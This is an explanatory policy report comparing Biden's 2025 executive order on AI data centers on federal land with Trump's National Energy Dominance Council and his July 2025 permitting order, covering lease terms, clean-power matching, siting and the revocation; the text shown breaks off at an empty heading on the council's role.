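# The US National Energy Dominance Council and Biden's Order on AI Infrastructure (EO 14141): A Comparison

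## The Biden order and the energy council: what each was set up to do

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, a plan for private companies to build data centers for artificial intelligence on federal land. On February 14, his successor, Donald Trump, signed Executive Order 14213, which created the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that advises the president on how to produce more energy. Both presidents gave leadership in AI as a reason, but their orders work differently. Biden directed two departments to lease land by set dates and on set terms. The council's members advise the president, and its staff coordinate the agencies that have the power to lease land and grant permits. The council owns no land and has neither of those powers itself.

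An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can revoke it. The Biden order and the order that founded the council (the founding order) end with the same standard clauses, which require agencies to stay within existing law and available funds and give no one a right to sue if the government fails to follow the order. Executive orders bind agencies, not companies, so Biden's order used leases to reach developers. A developer who wanted a federal site, meaning land that a federal agency manages and offers to private firms, would have had to accept the conditions in the lease. A signed lease would probably have been harder for a later president to undo than the order itself.

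The council has no comparable tool, and it lasts only as long as a president wants it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Energy Dominance Council Act of 2025* (2025), a draft bill from April 2025, proposed to make the council more durable by writing it into the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

### Why power, and why federal land

Training a large AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips running around the clock for weeks or months. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers of all kinds used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national demand. According to the Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race* (2025), the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body,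 put the share at about 9 percent by 2030 in the highest of its growth scenarios.

The Biden administration wanted "gigawatt-scale" data centers, according to its announcement, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. A data center drawing one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, about a twentieth of what all US data centers used in 2023. A site that size may need new power plants and transmission lines before it can start operating, and those need permits. "Everybody comes in to complain to me about permitting," Jarrod Agen, the council's executive director, said at an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, according to its transcript, *The National Energy Dominance Council* (2025).

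Federal land shortens some of this. The government already owns the land and runs many of the environmental reviews, so it can choose parcels near high-voltage lines and start the paperwork before it has a tenant. Federal land also appealed to Biden because the government could set terms for its tenants. Trump's officials have emphasized opening land up. *The State of American Energy Dominance* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, records a February 2026 speech by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the council. He listed "unleashing the public lands" as part of its remit, alongside electric generation, oil and gas, and critical minerals. He also boasted of environmental assessments that had once taken a year and now took 12 days.

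### The Biden order: sites, bids, leases

The official text, the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), fills 21 pages and begins with five guiding principles for the agencies. The building of AI infrastructure should:

1. advance national security and American leadership in AI;
2. advance economic competitiveness, with room for small developers as well as large ones;
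3. put the United States ahead in running data centers on clean power;
4. leave energy costs for consumers and businesses no higher, and have strong community support;
5. benefit the workers who do the building.

The Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of Energy each had until February 28, 2025, to identify, "if possible", at least three sites where a company could have a frontier AI data center running by the end of 2027. A frontier data center is one that can produce a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. Biden gave the secretaries ten characteristics to look for. Several concerned engineering, such as suitable ground and a nearby high-voltage line. Others were meant to keep projects away from places likely to cause delay or harm, such as protected waters, the habitat of endangered species, and districts with persistently bad air. Interior had until March 15 to find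 land for the power plants that would supply the data centers and to designate at least five zones for geothermal energy. The secretaries also had to determine whether they had legal authority to lease each parcel, and only parcels they could legally lease could go to bidders.

The Defense and Energy Departments were to invite competing proposals by March 31, with submissions due within 30 days. Each applicant had to name a site and submit a schedule, a financing plan, construction plans and a plan for eventually dismantling the facility. It also had to describe the AI training it meant to do there and how it would secure the laboratory. A month is little time to prepare all this for a project of this size, so the deadline would have favored firms that already had plans. Biden seems to have recognized this risk, since he told the secretaries to give technical help to smaller bidders and to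 choose at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organizations, if a qualified one applied.

The secretaries were to announce winners by June 30, after weighing sixteen criteria ranging from the applicant's finances and engineers to the effect on other customers' electricity bills. Winning only allowed a company to apply for a lease and the federal permits it needed, and agencies were to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. To make that schedule feasible, the Defense Department was to study the environmental effects of AI data centers in general while the bidding was still open. Later reviews of particular sites could then build on that study. The National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions, governed those reviews. The Energy Department was to look for underused connection points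 on the grid and work out with grid operators what upgrades the chosen sites would need.

The leases would also set target dates of January 1, 2026, for starting construction and December 31, 2027, for full operation. The plan allowed just under three years from Biden's signature to a working gigawatt-scale data center.

In return for the land, developers would pay all costs, including the government's own environmental reviews, new transmission lines and rent at fair market value. They would also procure enough new clean power to match their consumption hour by hour. But many of the lease terms had little to do with energy, so a comparison with an energy council can cover only part of what Biden wanted from these sites. Operators would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the Commerce Department, to evaluate their models for national-security risks. They would report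 on their investors, draw up plans to offer spare computing capacity to startups, and either buy an appropriate share of their most advanced chips from US factories or work toward doing so.

Biden's order was worded as binding, full of "shall" and calendar dates, but in practice it left a reluctant secretary plenty of discretion. The search for sites was qualified by "if possible", and the lease terms applied only as far as the secretaries judged them consistent with their legal authority and with national defense, national security or the public interest. All the deadlines fell after Biden had left office, so the people who had to meet them worked for Trump.

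### The council: members, duties and an unpublished strategy

Trump's order, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025), is three pages long. It places the council in the Executive Office of the President, with the Interior Secretary as chair and the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, as vice chair. Seventeen other officials have seats by virtue of their jobs, including the secretaries of State, Treasury, Defense, Agriculture, Commerce and Transportation, the Attorney General, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, the budget director, the trade representative, and the president's senior advisers on the economy, domestic policy, national security, science and the environment. The president can add more agency heads, so a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), gives the membership as "at least 19".

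The council has five standing duties, all of them advisory:

- advising on how the president can use his authority to produce more energy;
- advising on better processes for everything from permitting to export;
- recommending a National Energy Dominance Strategy with long-range goals;
- helping the government and private energy companies cooperate;
- advising on how to keep energy production policies consistent.

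Agencies must give the council information and assistance when its chair makes a reasonable request. The council reports to the office of the White House chief of staff, and its chair sits on the National Security Council.

Trump also gave the council tasks for its first 100 days, which Morgan Lewis calculated would end on May 25, 2025. The council had to recommend a plan for raising public awareness of energy issues, review the markets that matter most for powering homes, cars and factories, and advise on investment incentives and on practices that raise energy costs. It had to consult state, local and tribal officials and people from the private sector. Its most concrete task was to tell the president what each agency could do under existing law to increase energy production. The order's examples are rapidly increasing electricity capacity, speeding up approvals, building gas pipelines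 to regions such as New England, reopening closed power plants, and bringing small modular nuclear reactors online.

The order creating the energy council mentions AI once, in its opening statement of policy, which lists leading the world in AI as one of several reasons to expand energy production, along with reviving manufacturing and restoring peace. The order does not mention data centers.

The council's staff have described a more active job than its founding order suggests. Cai and Lefebvre (2025) reported in *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council* that Trump's advisers modeled the body on the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, which coordinate departments on the president's behalf. Agen called his team "a start up within the White House", with staff who came directly from industry. Blake Deeley, one of his deputies, told the FDD audience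 that the council was meant as "kind of a one-stop shop" for energy companies with a permitting or transmission problem. At the same event Peter Lake, then the council's senior director for power, said the team had taken six weeks to prepare the four executive orders on nuclear power that Trump signed in May 2025. These are the staff's own accounts of their influence, but the nuclear example shows how an advisory body can get results by drafting orders for the president to sign.

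Power for AI has since become a large part of the council's work. Lake helped drive White House proposals to connect data centers to the grid quickly while shielding other customers from the cost, according to *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump's Energy Dominance Council* (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2026). He left at the end of July 2026, and the notice for CSIS's *Powering America* (2026) shows that Nick Elliot held the post by September.

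The council cannot lease federal land, but its chair, Doug Burgum, also runs the Interior Department, which manages much of that land. He can act on the council's recommendations there.

There is no sign that the council has published its National Energy Dominance Strategy, though Trump may have received one privately. The founding order required only that the council give the strategy to the president, and set no deadline, since the strategy is not on the 100-day list. Around the 100-day mark, Anchondo and Stevenson's *'Black box'* (2025) still treated the strategy as forthcoming. *One Year In* (2026), by the government-relations firm Tiber Creek Group, credits the council with six accomplishments, none of which is a strategy. A June 2026 copy of the Department of Energy's *About NEDC* lists the duty to produce the strategy and several related executive orders, but no strategy document.

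Jeremy Harrell, a supporter of the council who heads the conservative clean-energy group ClearPath, told Anchondo and Stevenson that it would be less about reports than "direct action". But Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found the council's functions unclear. At the time, the White House would not say who worked there or how often members met. By October 2025, Bravender (2025) had described the staff in *Here's who's staffing the White House energy council* as a small team of political insiders and people from the energy industry. Even so, a year later Elder (2026) charged in *Trump's Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* that the council "operates in secrecy". That is too strong, since its staff speak at public events, but the council has no published strategy, so outsiders have to infer its plans from speeches and the projects it backs.

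### Three orders in 2025

The founding order did not amend, revoke or mention the Biden order. The two were in force together for a little over five months, until Trump signed Executive Order 14318 (the July 2025 order).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 14 | Biden signs Executive Order 14141, the Biden order |
| January 20 | Trump takes office |
| February 14 | Trump signs Executive Order 14213, which creates the council |
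| February 28 to June 30 | The Biden order's deadlines for sites, solicitations and winners fall due |
| May 25 | The council's first 100 days end |
| July 23 | Trump signs Executive Order 14318, on data center permitting, which revokes the Biden order; the council continues |

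## Which power sources each approach requires, allows or favors

Biden let developers on federal sites use any mix of power plants that passed a strict test. Trump has set no such test, but his orders name the energy sources he wants to expand, and his Interior Department has held up wind and solar projects. Both presidents' lists include nuclear and geothermal power.

### The clean-power clause

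Biden's test is a single lease condition, section 4(h)(ii) of his order. By the time a frontier data center was running, its developers had to "have procured sufficient new clean power generation resources with capacity value" to meet its planned needs, according to the Federal Register text. They could sign contracts with power companies instead of building the plants themselves, and the plants did not have to stand on federal land. But besides being clean, the supply had to pass four tests:

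- New generation. Existing plants did not count. If a data center bought the output of an old solar farm, the farm's previous customers would have to replace it, perhaps with power from gas.
- Capacity value. This is the part of a plant's maximum output that grid planners can count on when supply is tightest. A solar farm has little capacity value in a region where demand peaks after sunset.
- Hourly matching. The clean plants had to supply power in the same hours in which the data center used it. Many companies that advertise 100 percent renewable electricity match only their yearly total, so they can run on gas at night and make up for it with extra solar at noon.
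- Deliverability. The grid had to be able to carry the power to the data center. A wind farm in Texas, whose main grid has only weak links to its neighbors, could not have served a data center in Virginia.

Biden explained in the order's policy section that he wanted to keep data centers from taking clean power from other users, leaving the grid short of capacity or raising its emissions. Matching a data center's demand with clean power on an annual basis would not have been enough to do this, since its nighttime demand could still keep a coal plant open.

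Section 3(e) of EO 14141 counts a plant as clean energy if it emits little or no carbon dioxide while operating. The definition includes solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal and marine energy, along with nuclear fission and fusion. It also covers fossil-fuel plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide over the year and store it permanently. Methane that leaks from the wells and pipelines supplying a gas plant does not affect whether the plant qualifies.

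Biden did not define "new", "capacity value" or "deliverable", or say how many hours a developer could miss. The defense and energy secretaries would have had to settle these questions when they drafted the leases. They could also have used their discretion over lease terms to loosen or omit the condition. Biden may have meant "new" strictly, because he told the secretaries to choose sites by looking for planned power plants nearby that had no buyer yet and had not begun construction.

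### A worked example

A data center that draws a constant 1,000 megawatts (MW) uses 24,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. If its developer contracts for new solar farms that together produce 3,000 MW for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen, the farms also generate 24,000 MWh a day.

The solar farms' output does not match the data center's use hour by hour. During the eight sunny hours, the data center uses 8,000 MWh, which leaves a surplus of 16,000 MWh. During the sixteen dark hours, it needs 16,000 MWh and the solar farms supply none. To pass the hourly test, the developer would have to store the whole surplus and release it at 1,000 MW through the night.

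This ignores the energy batteries lose and assumes every day is sunny. A developer would need more panels, more storage or a second source to get through cloudy weeks. Without storage, the solar farms would probably fall short on capacity value too. If planners credited them with, say, 20 percent of their maximum output, they would count for only 600 MW of the 1,000 MW needed.

The same data center could try other sources. The table assumes that the grid can deliver the power in each case.

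| Supply for the 1,000 MW data center | Clean? | New? | Matches every hour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New solar, no storage | Yes | Yes | No, only a third of use | Fails |
| New solar with 16,000 MWh of storage | Yes | Yes | Yes, on sunny days | Passes |
| New 1,000 MW reactor | Yes | Yes | Yes, except when refueling | Passes |
| Existing 1,000 MW reactor | Yes | No | Yes, except when refueling | Fails |
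| New gas plant, no carbon capture | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| New gas plant, 90 percent capture and permanent storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |

An existing reactor is as clean and steady as a new one and does not qualify only because it already serves other customers. A restarted reactor would add power that the grid was not getting, but Biden did not say whether that made it new. Any reactor also shuts down for some weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel, and the developer would need another clean source for that time.

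The end-of-2027 target for full operation would have narrowed the choice of power sources further. The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia took about a decade to build, and no large US gas plant was capturing 90 percent of its carbon dioxide when Biden signed the order. So although his definition was broad, most developers would probably have had to start with solar, wind and batteries, unless the secretaries had accepted a contract for a reactor due later.

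### What Trump's orders list

Trump's founding order opens with a call to "expand all forms of reliable and affordable energy production". The next sentence in the Federal Register text lists the country's energy assets, among them oil, natural gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and flowing water, but not wind, solar or batteries. The list begins with "including", so it does not formally rule anything out, and Trump later told the council to consult on expanding "all forms of energy production", without the word "reliable". Still, the omission seems deliberate, because the list includes even lease condensates, a light oil that comes up with natural gas, but leaves out wind and solar, which generate about a sixth of US electricity.

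The list in the July 2025 order matters more in practice because it helps determine which projects can get faster permits and federal financing. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers large data centers and the equipment they depend on. It names power equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, plus "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources".

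That phrase combines two qualities. Operators can turn a dispatchable plant up or down on demand, while a baseload plant runs around the clock. US reactors seldom change their output, and many gas turbines run only when demand peaks. A solar farm with large batteries might count as dispatchable, but Trump did not say so. Data centers and transmission lines qualify for help whatever the power source. A developer could therefore get help for a solar-powered data center and its transmission lines but not for the solar farm.

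| Source | Biden order's definition of clean energy | Founding order's list | July 2025 order's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Included | Included, as uranium | Included |
| Geothermal | Included | Included | Included |
| Hydropower | Included | Included | Not named |
| Wind and solar | Included | Not named | Not named |
| Batteries | Included when paired with clean sources | Not named | Not named |
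| Gas and coal | Only with 90 percent capture and permanent storage | Included | Included |
| Oil | Only with 90 percent capture and permanent storage | Included | Not named |

Both presidents went beyond listing nuclear and geothermal power. Biden told the Interior Department to set up a program with its own staff to speed geothermal leasing, including on land already under an oil and gas lease. He also asked agencies to consider steps to support his administration's November 2024 plan for expanding nuclear power. Trump put small modular reactors on the council's 100-day list. A new reactor or geothermal plant built for a data center could have satisfied Biden's clause and would fit both of Trump's lists. The presidents differ on older plants. Trump wants closed ones reopened, and nothing in his two orders would stop a data center from buying the output of a reactor that already serves other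 customers.

### Two meanings of "fuel-neutral"

"Fuel-neutral" can mean that a policy sets developers no conditions about fuel, or that it treats all energy sources alike. People who use the term do not always say which they mean, and whether it fits the council depends on the meaning.

Trump's approach is neutral in the sense that neither the founding order nor the July 2025 order makes a data center's permit or lease depend on where its power comes from. The Biden order did set such conditions.

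Neither administration has treated all power sources alike. Biden favored clean sources but applied the same four tests to each of them. The Trump administration has restricted wind and solar, although the council's founding order could be read as evenhanded if "all forms" is taken literally. Most of the restrictions came from Burgum's Interior Department, and none came from the council itself.

### The limits on wind and solar

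On July 15, 2025, an Interior memo required three levels of review, including one by Burgum, for the department's wind and solar decisions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting*. Canary Media's *US judge halts Trump admin’s blockade on new wind and solar projects* reported that the memo listed nearly 70 types of permits and other steps that needed his sign-off. Non-renewable projects did not need the same checks, according to PV Tech's *US Solar industry demands end to DOI’s ‘unequal’ PV permitting pause*.

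The Department of the Interior also ended fee discounts for wind and solar on public land. Its announcement, *Interior ends preferential treatment for unreliable, subsidy-dependent wind and solar energy*, described the changes as "levelling the playing field" for sources such as coal and gas. Other policies shut wind and solar developers out of an online tool for environmental reviews and effectively barred their projects from federal land, according to the Washington Examiner's *Doug Burgum blasts court ruling*.

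The effects reached private land because Interior has a say in some projects there too. Heatmap, an energy news site, reported on a letter in which the Solar Energy Industries Association and more than 140 companies described "a nearly complete moratorium" on permits for any project that involved the department. In a January 2026 Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee letter, senators cited estimates that 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar and storage projects on federal land had been canceled or gone inactive. Not every delay began under Burgum. Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI* cites the Jackalope Wind project as an example, but the project's review has been stuck since March 2024, ten months before Trump took office.

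Interior has since relaxed its stance on solar. By March 2026 it was reviewing at least 20 large solar projects that had waited since the start of Trump's term, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Permitting Thaw*.

On April 21, 2026, Judge Denise Casper of the federal district court in Massachusetts temporarily blocked five of the policies, including the July memo, the ban on using the online tool and part of the order on federal land. Farah (2026) reported in *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies* that in June she let the lawsuit against them continue. The government appealed the next day, according to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *Renew Northeast v. U.S. Department of the Interior*. There is no sign of a ruling on that appeal yet.

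Casper's injunction protects only members of the nine trade associations that sued, according to Holland & Hart's *Federal court halts wind and solar permitting freeze*. Some of those members say they have had trouble using it. Three senators told Burgum in an August 27 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that his staff were making developers prove repeatedly that the injunction covered them. A separate pause on new wind approvals is no longer in effect. A court struck it down, and Interior dropped its appeal in June, according to *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026).

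Offshore wind has fared worst. In June 2026 the administration agreed to pay Invenergy $765 million to give up four leases, in exchange for investment in US oil and gas, according to Law360's *US Pays Energy Co. $765M To Give Up Offshore Wind Leases*. That deal is incompatible with "treating all sources alike." In October the administration sought to redo its approval of a wind project off Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo*.

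On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Congress designed to speed approvals for both renewable and fossil-fuel projects, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill*. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, reported that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat who helped write the law, wanted it to produce more renewable energy. The law could curb Trump's restrictions on renewables, but whether he will keep trying to block them is still "a big question", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Signs Permitting Bill That Could Curb His Attacks* (2026).

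### Reliability, cost and emissions

Trump's officials defend the unequal treatment on grounds of reliability. Adam Suess, an acting assistant secretary, said in the Department of the Interior announcement that energy dominance depends on "reliable baseload energy". Data centers need power at night, which solar panels alone cannot supply. On this view, wind and solar get less favor because they perform less reliably.

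Technology companies' choices give this some support. *US pulls ahead of China in building natural gas* (Patteson, 2026) reports that the companies have turned to gas because it can provide dispatchable power day and night. But they made those choices while the government was slowing down the alternatives, which weakens the evidence.

Clean matching can also cost more and take longer. In the example above, the developer needs 3,000 MW of solar and 16,000 MWh of storage to replace a 1,000 MW gas plant. At an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, the storage alone would cost $3.2 billion. Each extra plant may also need its own permits and grid connection. We don't know how much Biden's clause would have added to a real project's cost or timeline, because Trump revoked the order before any data center operated under it.

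Interior's review did not test reliability, which weakens the reliability defense. The review applied to facilities because they were wind or solar, even if they had enough batteries to run all night. Biden's clause was closer to a performance test, since planners can measure both capacity value and hourly matching. Trump's two orders use "reliable" and "dispatchable baseload" without defining either term.

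Critics reply that holding back wind and solar also slows the growth of supply, which the council is supposed to speed up. Their best evidence is a study by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, which Casper cited in her ruling. According to Canary Media, the study found that about 57 GW of capacity, mostly wind and solar, had been canceled or was at material risk of cancellation or of delay beyond 2029 because of the blocked policies. Developers may still build much of that, so 57 GW is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of the loss. If the plants averaged 30 percent of their maximum output, which is what the 57 GW measures, they would generate as much electricity in a year as 17 of the data centers in the example use, though not always when the data centers need it.

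The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has a much larger estimate, that Trump's energy policy could leave the country with 540 GW less renewable capacity (DiGangi, 2026, *Trump’s energy policy could cost US 540 GW of renewables, says NRDC*). But the group compared Trump's policy with a future that included "proactive policy" in favor of renewables, so the number covers far more than Interior's permits.

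The senators who wrote to Burgum in August called wind and solar the cheapest and fastest new sources to build. That may be true per megawatt-hour, but a data center running on them alone would also need storage, which adds to the cost.

A gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh. One that supplied the example data center all year would emit about 3.5 million tonnes, or about 350,000 tonnes if it captured 90 percent of its emissions. Solar panels and batteries would emit almost nothing in operation. The effect on national emissions depends on how much power gas and coal plants generate in place of the delayed wind and solar projects.

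## What was kept, dropped and replaced in 2025

Trump kept Biden's plan to put data centers on federal land but dropped most of its conditions. Biden's order stayed in force until July, while the Energy Department looked for sites under Trump's policies.

### From Trump's remark to the revocation

In his first days back in office, Trump canceled dozens of Biden's measures, including a 2023 order on AI safety, but not the infrastructure order. "I'd like to see federal lands opened up for data centers," he told reporters, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*. Both that report and The Independent's April article *U.S. energy department invites AI data center development at Los Alamos* interpreted the remark as a sign that he wanted to keep Biden's order. But the remark endorsed only the use of federal land, which Trump could support without accepting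 any of Biden's lease terms.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced 16 possible sites on April 3, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). They included Los Alamos and other national laboratories, and old uranium plants in Kentucky and Ohio. Four days later his department published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which gave companies, grid operators, tribes and local communities 30 days to comment. The department wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, almost exactly Biden's dates, but it credited the plan to an AI order that Trump had signed in January.

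The request did not require clean power. It asked companies which energy technologies they would most like to build beside a data center, and gave reactors, enhanced geothermal systems, fuel cells, and carbon capture and storage as examples. It cited a Biden-era program for building clean power on former nuclear-weapons land as a source of sample lease terms. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* reports that the department had already chosen solar projects for its Idaho and Savannah River sites under that program.

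By late June, officials were preparing orders on grid connections and federal land for data centers, according to four people familiar with the planning cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Trump plans executive orders to power AI growth in race with China* (2025). Section 4 of the order Trump signed on July 23, 2025, revokes the Biden order in one sentence, without giving a reason or keeping any part of it.

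The next day the Energy Department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It expected to invite proposals "in the coming months" and thought it could select partners by the end of the year, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025). All four had been on the April list. The department is unlikely to have chosen them in a day, so its search evidently began while the Biden order was in force and continued after the order was revoked.

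### Biden's deadlines

The Energy Department missed the Biden order's March 31 deadline for inviting bids, and so could not choose winners by the June 30 deadline. A week after the March deadline, the department wrote that its April request was for information and planning only and "does not constitute a solicitation".

It is harder to say whether the Energy Department met the first deadline. Biden told it to identify at least three sites by February 28, and Wright announced 16 five weeks after that. The department may have had a private list in time, since Biden did not require it to publish the sites until the bidding opened. It is also unclear whether the Defense Department ever identified its own three sites, or whether the Interior Department designated the five geothermal zones due on March 15.

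Another group of tasks was due on July 13, ten days before Trump revoked the order. They included a report on how AI data centers affect other customers' electricity prices and a list of ten promising sites for new reactors. It is unclear whether anyone finished them. The remaining deadlines, including the target of issuing all construction permits by the end of 2025, fell after the revocation.

Idaho seems to have been the first of the four sites to invite proposals, on September 8, more than five months after Biden's date. Applicants had until November 7, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*. They therefore had two months to prepare instead of the one Biden had allowed, so the department accepted a slower but more realistic schedule.

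### The provisions compared

The table compares the main provisions of the Biden order with the Energy Department's April request and the July 2025 order. "Dropped" means that the president no longer told agencies to include the term, though an agency could still write something similar into a particular lease.

| Provision | Biden order | April 2025 request | July 2025 order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
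| Federal land | Leases on Defense and Energy land | Leases or easements, 16 Energy sites under study | Interior, Energy and Defense to offer sites | Kept |
| Target dates | Start by January 1, 2026; full operation by end of 2027 | Start by end of 2025; operation by end of 2027 | None | Kept in April only |
| Grid costs | Developer pays | Developer may have to pay | Not mentioned | Kept in April as an option |
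| Faster environmental review | Categorical exclusions and dedicated staff for federal sites | Questions on what would speed permits | Categorical exclusions for large projects anywhere | Kept and widened |
| Federal financing | Agencies to check existing loan programs | None offered | New initiative for loans, grants and other aid | Widened |
| Clean power | Required, hour by hour | Questions on preferred technologies | Not required | Dropped |
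| Labor standards | A factor in choosing winners | Questions on workforce needs | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Security of model weights | Required standards | General questions on site security | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Computing for small firms | Plan to offer spare capacity | Question on credits for researchers | Not mentioned | Dropped |
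| US-made chips | Buy a share, or plan to | Question on which parts US factories can make | Aid for chip factories | Replaced |

Trump kept Biden's push for faster environmental review more fully than any other part of the order. Both presidents told agencies to find existing categorical exclusions, which cover classes of actions that normally need no detailed federal environmental review, and to create new ones. Both also gave the Army 180 days to review, with data centers in mind, its nationwide permits, which are standing approvals for routine work in wetlands and streams. In January 2025 Just Security, a law and policy site, warned that Biden's end-of-2025 target for permits put winning the AI race ahead of careful scrutiny, and that exclusions for geothermal projects could hide real environmental damage.

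The government continued its policy of accelerating geothermal power development but credited it to a different president's orders. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM takes steps to accelerate geothermal energy development* presented one set of exclusions as support for Biden's AI infrastructure order. In a later announcement with the same title, the agency credited a new exclusion to Trump's energy orders. Interior also included geothermal projects in the emergency review procedures it announced in April 2025 and confirmed in May that it would use those procedures, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Interior Department Streamlines NEPA, ESA, NHPA Reviews for Geothermal Energy Projects*.

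Biden's leases would have made developers pay for new transmission, including costs that fell on grid companies outside the lease. This matters even to people who live far from a federal site, because their utility could otherwise pass the cost on to them. A $200 million line for one data center, spread over a million customers, would cost each of them $200. The April 2025 request included nearly the same term, but only as one that leases "could include". Trump's July 2025 order does not address who pays for transmission.

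Part of the idea returned at Idaho National Laboratory. The Energy Department expected projects there to be viable without direct government funding (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). That protects taxpayers, but it does not by itself determine who pays for grid upgrades.

Biden's labor standards were less binding than the other dropped terms. Bidders had to submit a plan for labor standards such as paying prevailing wages, hiring registered apprentices and signing a collective agreement with unions before hiring began. The secretaries would have weighed the plan when choosing winners, but the order did not list these standards among the required lease terms.

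Biden's security terms were stricter. He wanted leases to require government evaluations of AI models and federal standards for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Trump's *AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on the same day as the July 2025 order, recommended high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *Energy, Data Centers, and the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The Trump administration therefore kept some concern with security, at least for the government's own computing.

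Biden's plan to share computing power with small firms also survived in a weaker form, with different beneficiaries. In April the Energy Department suggested computing credits for its own researchers and for local universities, and at its Idaho site it let applicants propose computing resources as part of a deal. Biden would have pushed data center owners to buy American chips, while Trump instead made chip factories eligible for government aid.

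### What the July 2025 order put in their place

Biden's order dealt mainly with a handful of federal sites, while Trump's replacement also covers large data centers and their suppliers on private land. It defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI work, including training models, running them for users, simulation and generating synthetic data. A 150 MW center that only answers chatbot queries qualifies under Trump's order, but it probably would not have qualified under Biden's, which required the capacity to produce a state-of-the-art model.

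To get the order's benefits, a project has to be a "qualifying project". A data center, or a project that supplies data centers, can reach that status in any of four ways:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 MW of electrical load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

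Any data center that meets the definition passes the 100 MW test, so the other three ways to qualify matter mostly for suppliers. A gas plant or transmission line adds little load of its own, so its developer would have to qualify through the $500 million test, a national-security purpose or a designation by one of the four secretaries. The order gives the secretaries no criteria for designating projects.

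A new Commerce Department initiative could support qualifying projects through loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives or offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project produces. The order provides no money for this, but tells agencies to look for existing funds they could use. Biden similarly told agencies to check whether their loan programs could help developers on federal sites.

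The order also keeps some federal aid from triggering an environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act applies to major federal actions, and Trump told agencies to presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to count as one. The presumption would cover a $900 million federal loan for a $2 billion power plant, which is 45 percent of the cost, but not a $1.1 billion loan. The plant could still need a review if it leased federal land or required a federal permit.

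Trump gave agencies ten days to report the categorical exclusions they already had. Biden had given them 60 days to assess theirs and 120 days to propose new ones, which they could adopt only after public comment. Trump set no deadline for new exclusions and told agencies to rely on "any sufficient basis" for creating them.

Trump also opened the FAST-41 permitting program to more projects. The program, created by a 2015 law, posts each project's permit schedule on a public website and has one office coordinate the agencies involved. Data storage projects could already use it, and the July 2025 order adds related energy and manufacturing projects, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development*. The program's director "may" designate a qualifying project but does not have to, so Nelson Mullins overstates the change when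 it describes inclusion as automatic.

Trump's order gives officials more freedom over land than Biden's did. The Interior and Energy Departments are to offer sites that they identify after consulting industry. The Defense Secretary is to competitively lease land on military bases when he considers it "necessary or desirable". The order sets no minimum number of sites and no date for a data center to open.

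State and local governments usually decide where a data center can go, although its power lines, pipelines or power plants may need federal approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The law firm Nelson Mullins suggests that building on federal land could let developers avoid state oversight. In April, however, the Energy Department said it expected developers to comply with state and local electricity rules.

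### The council's part

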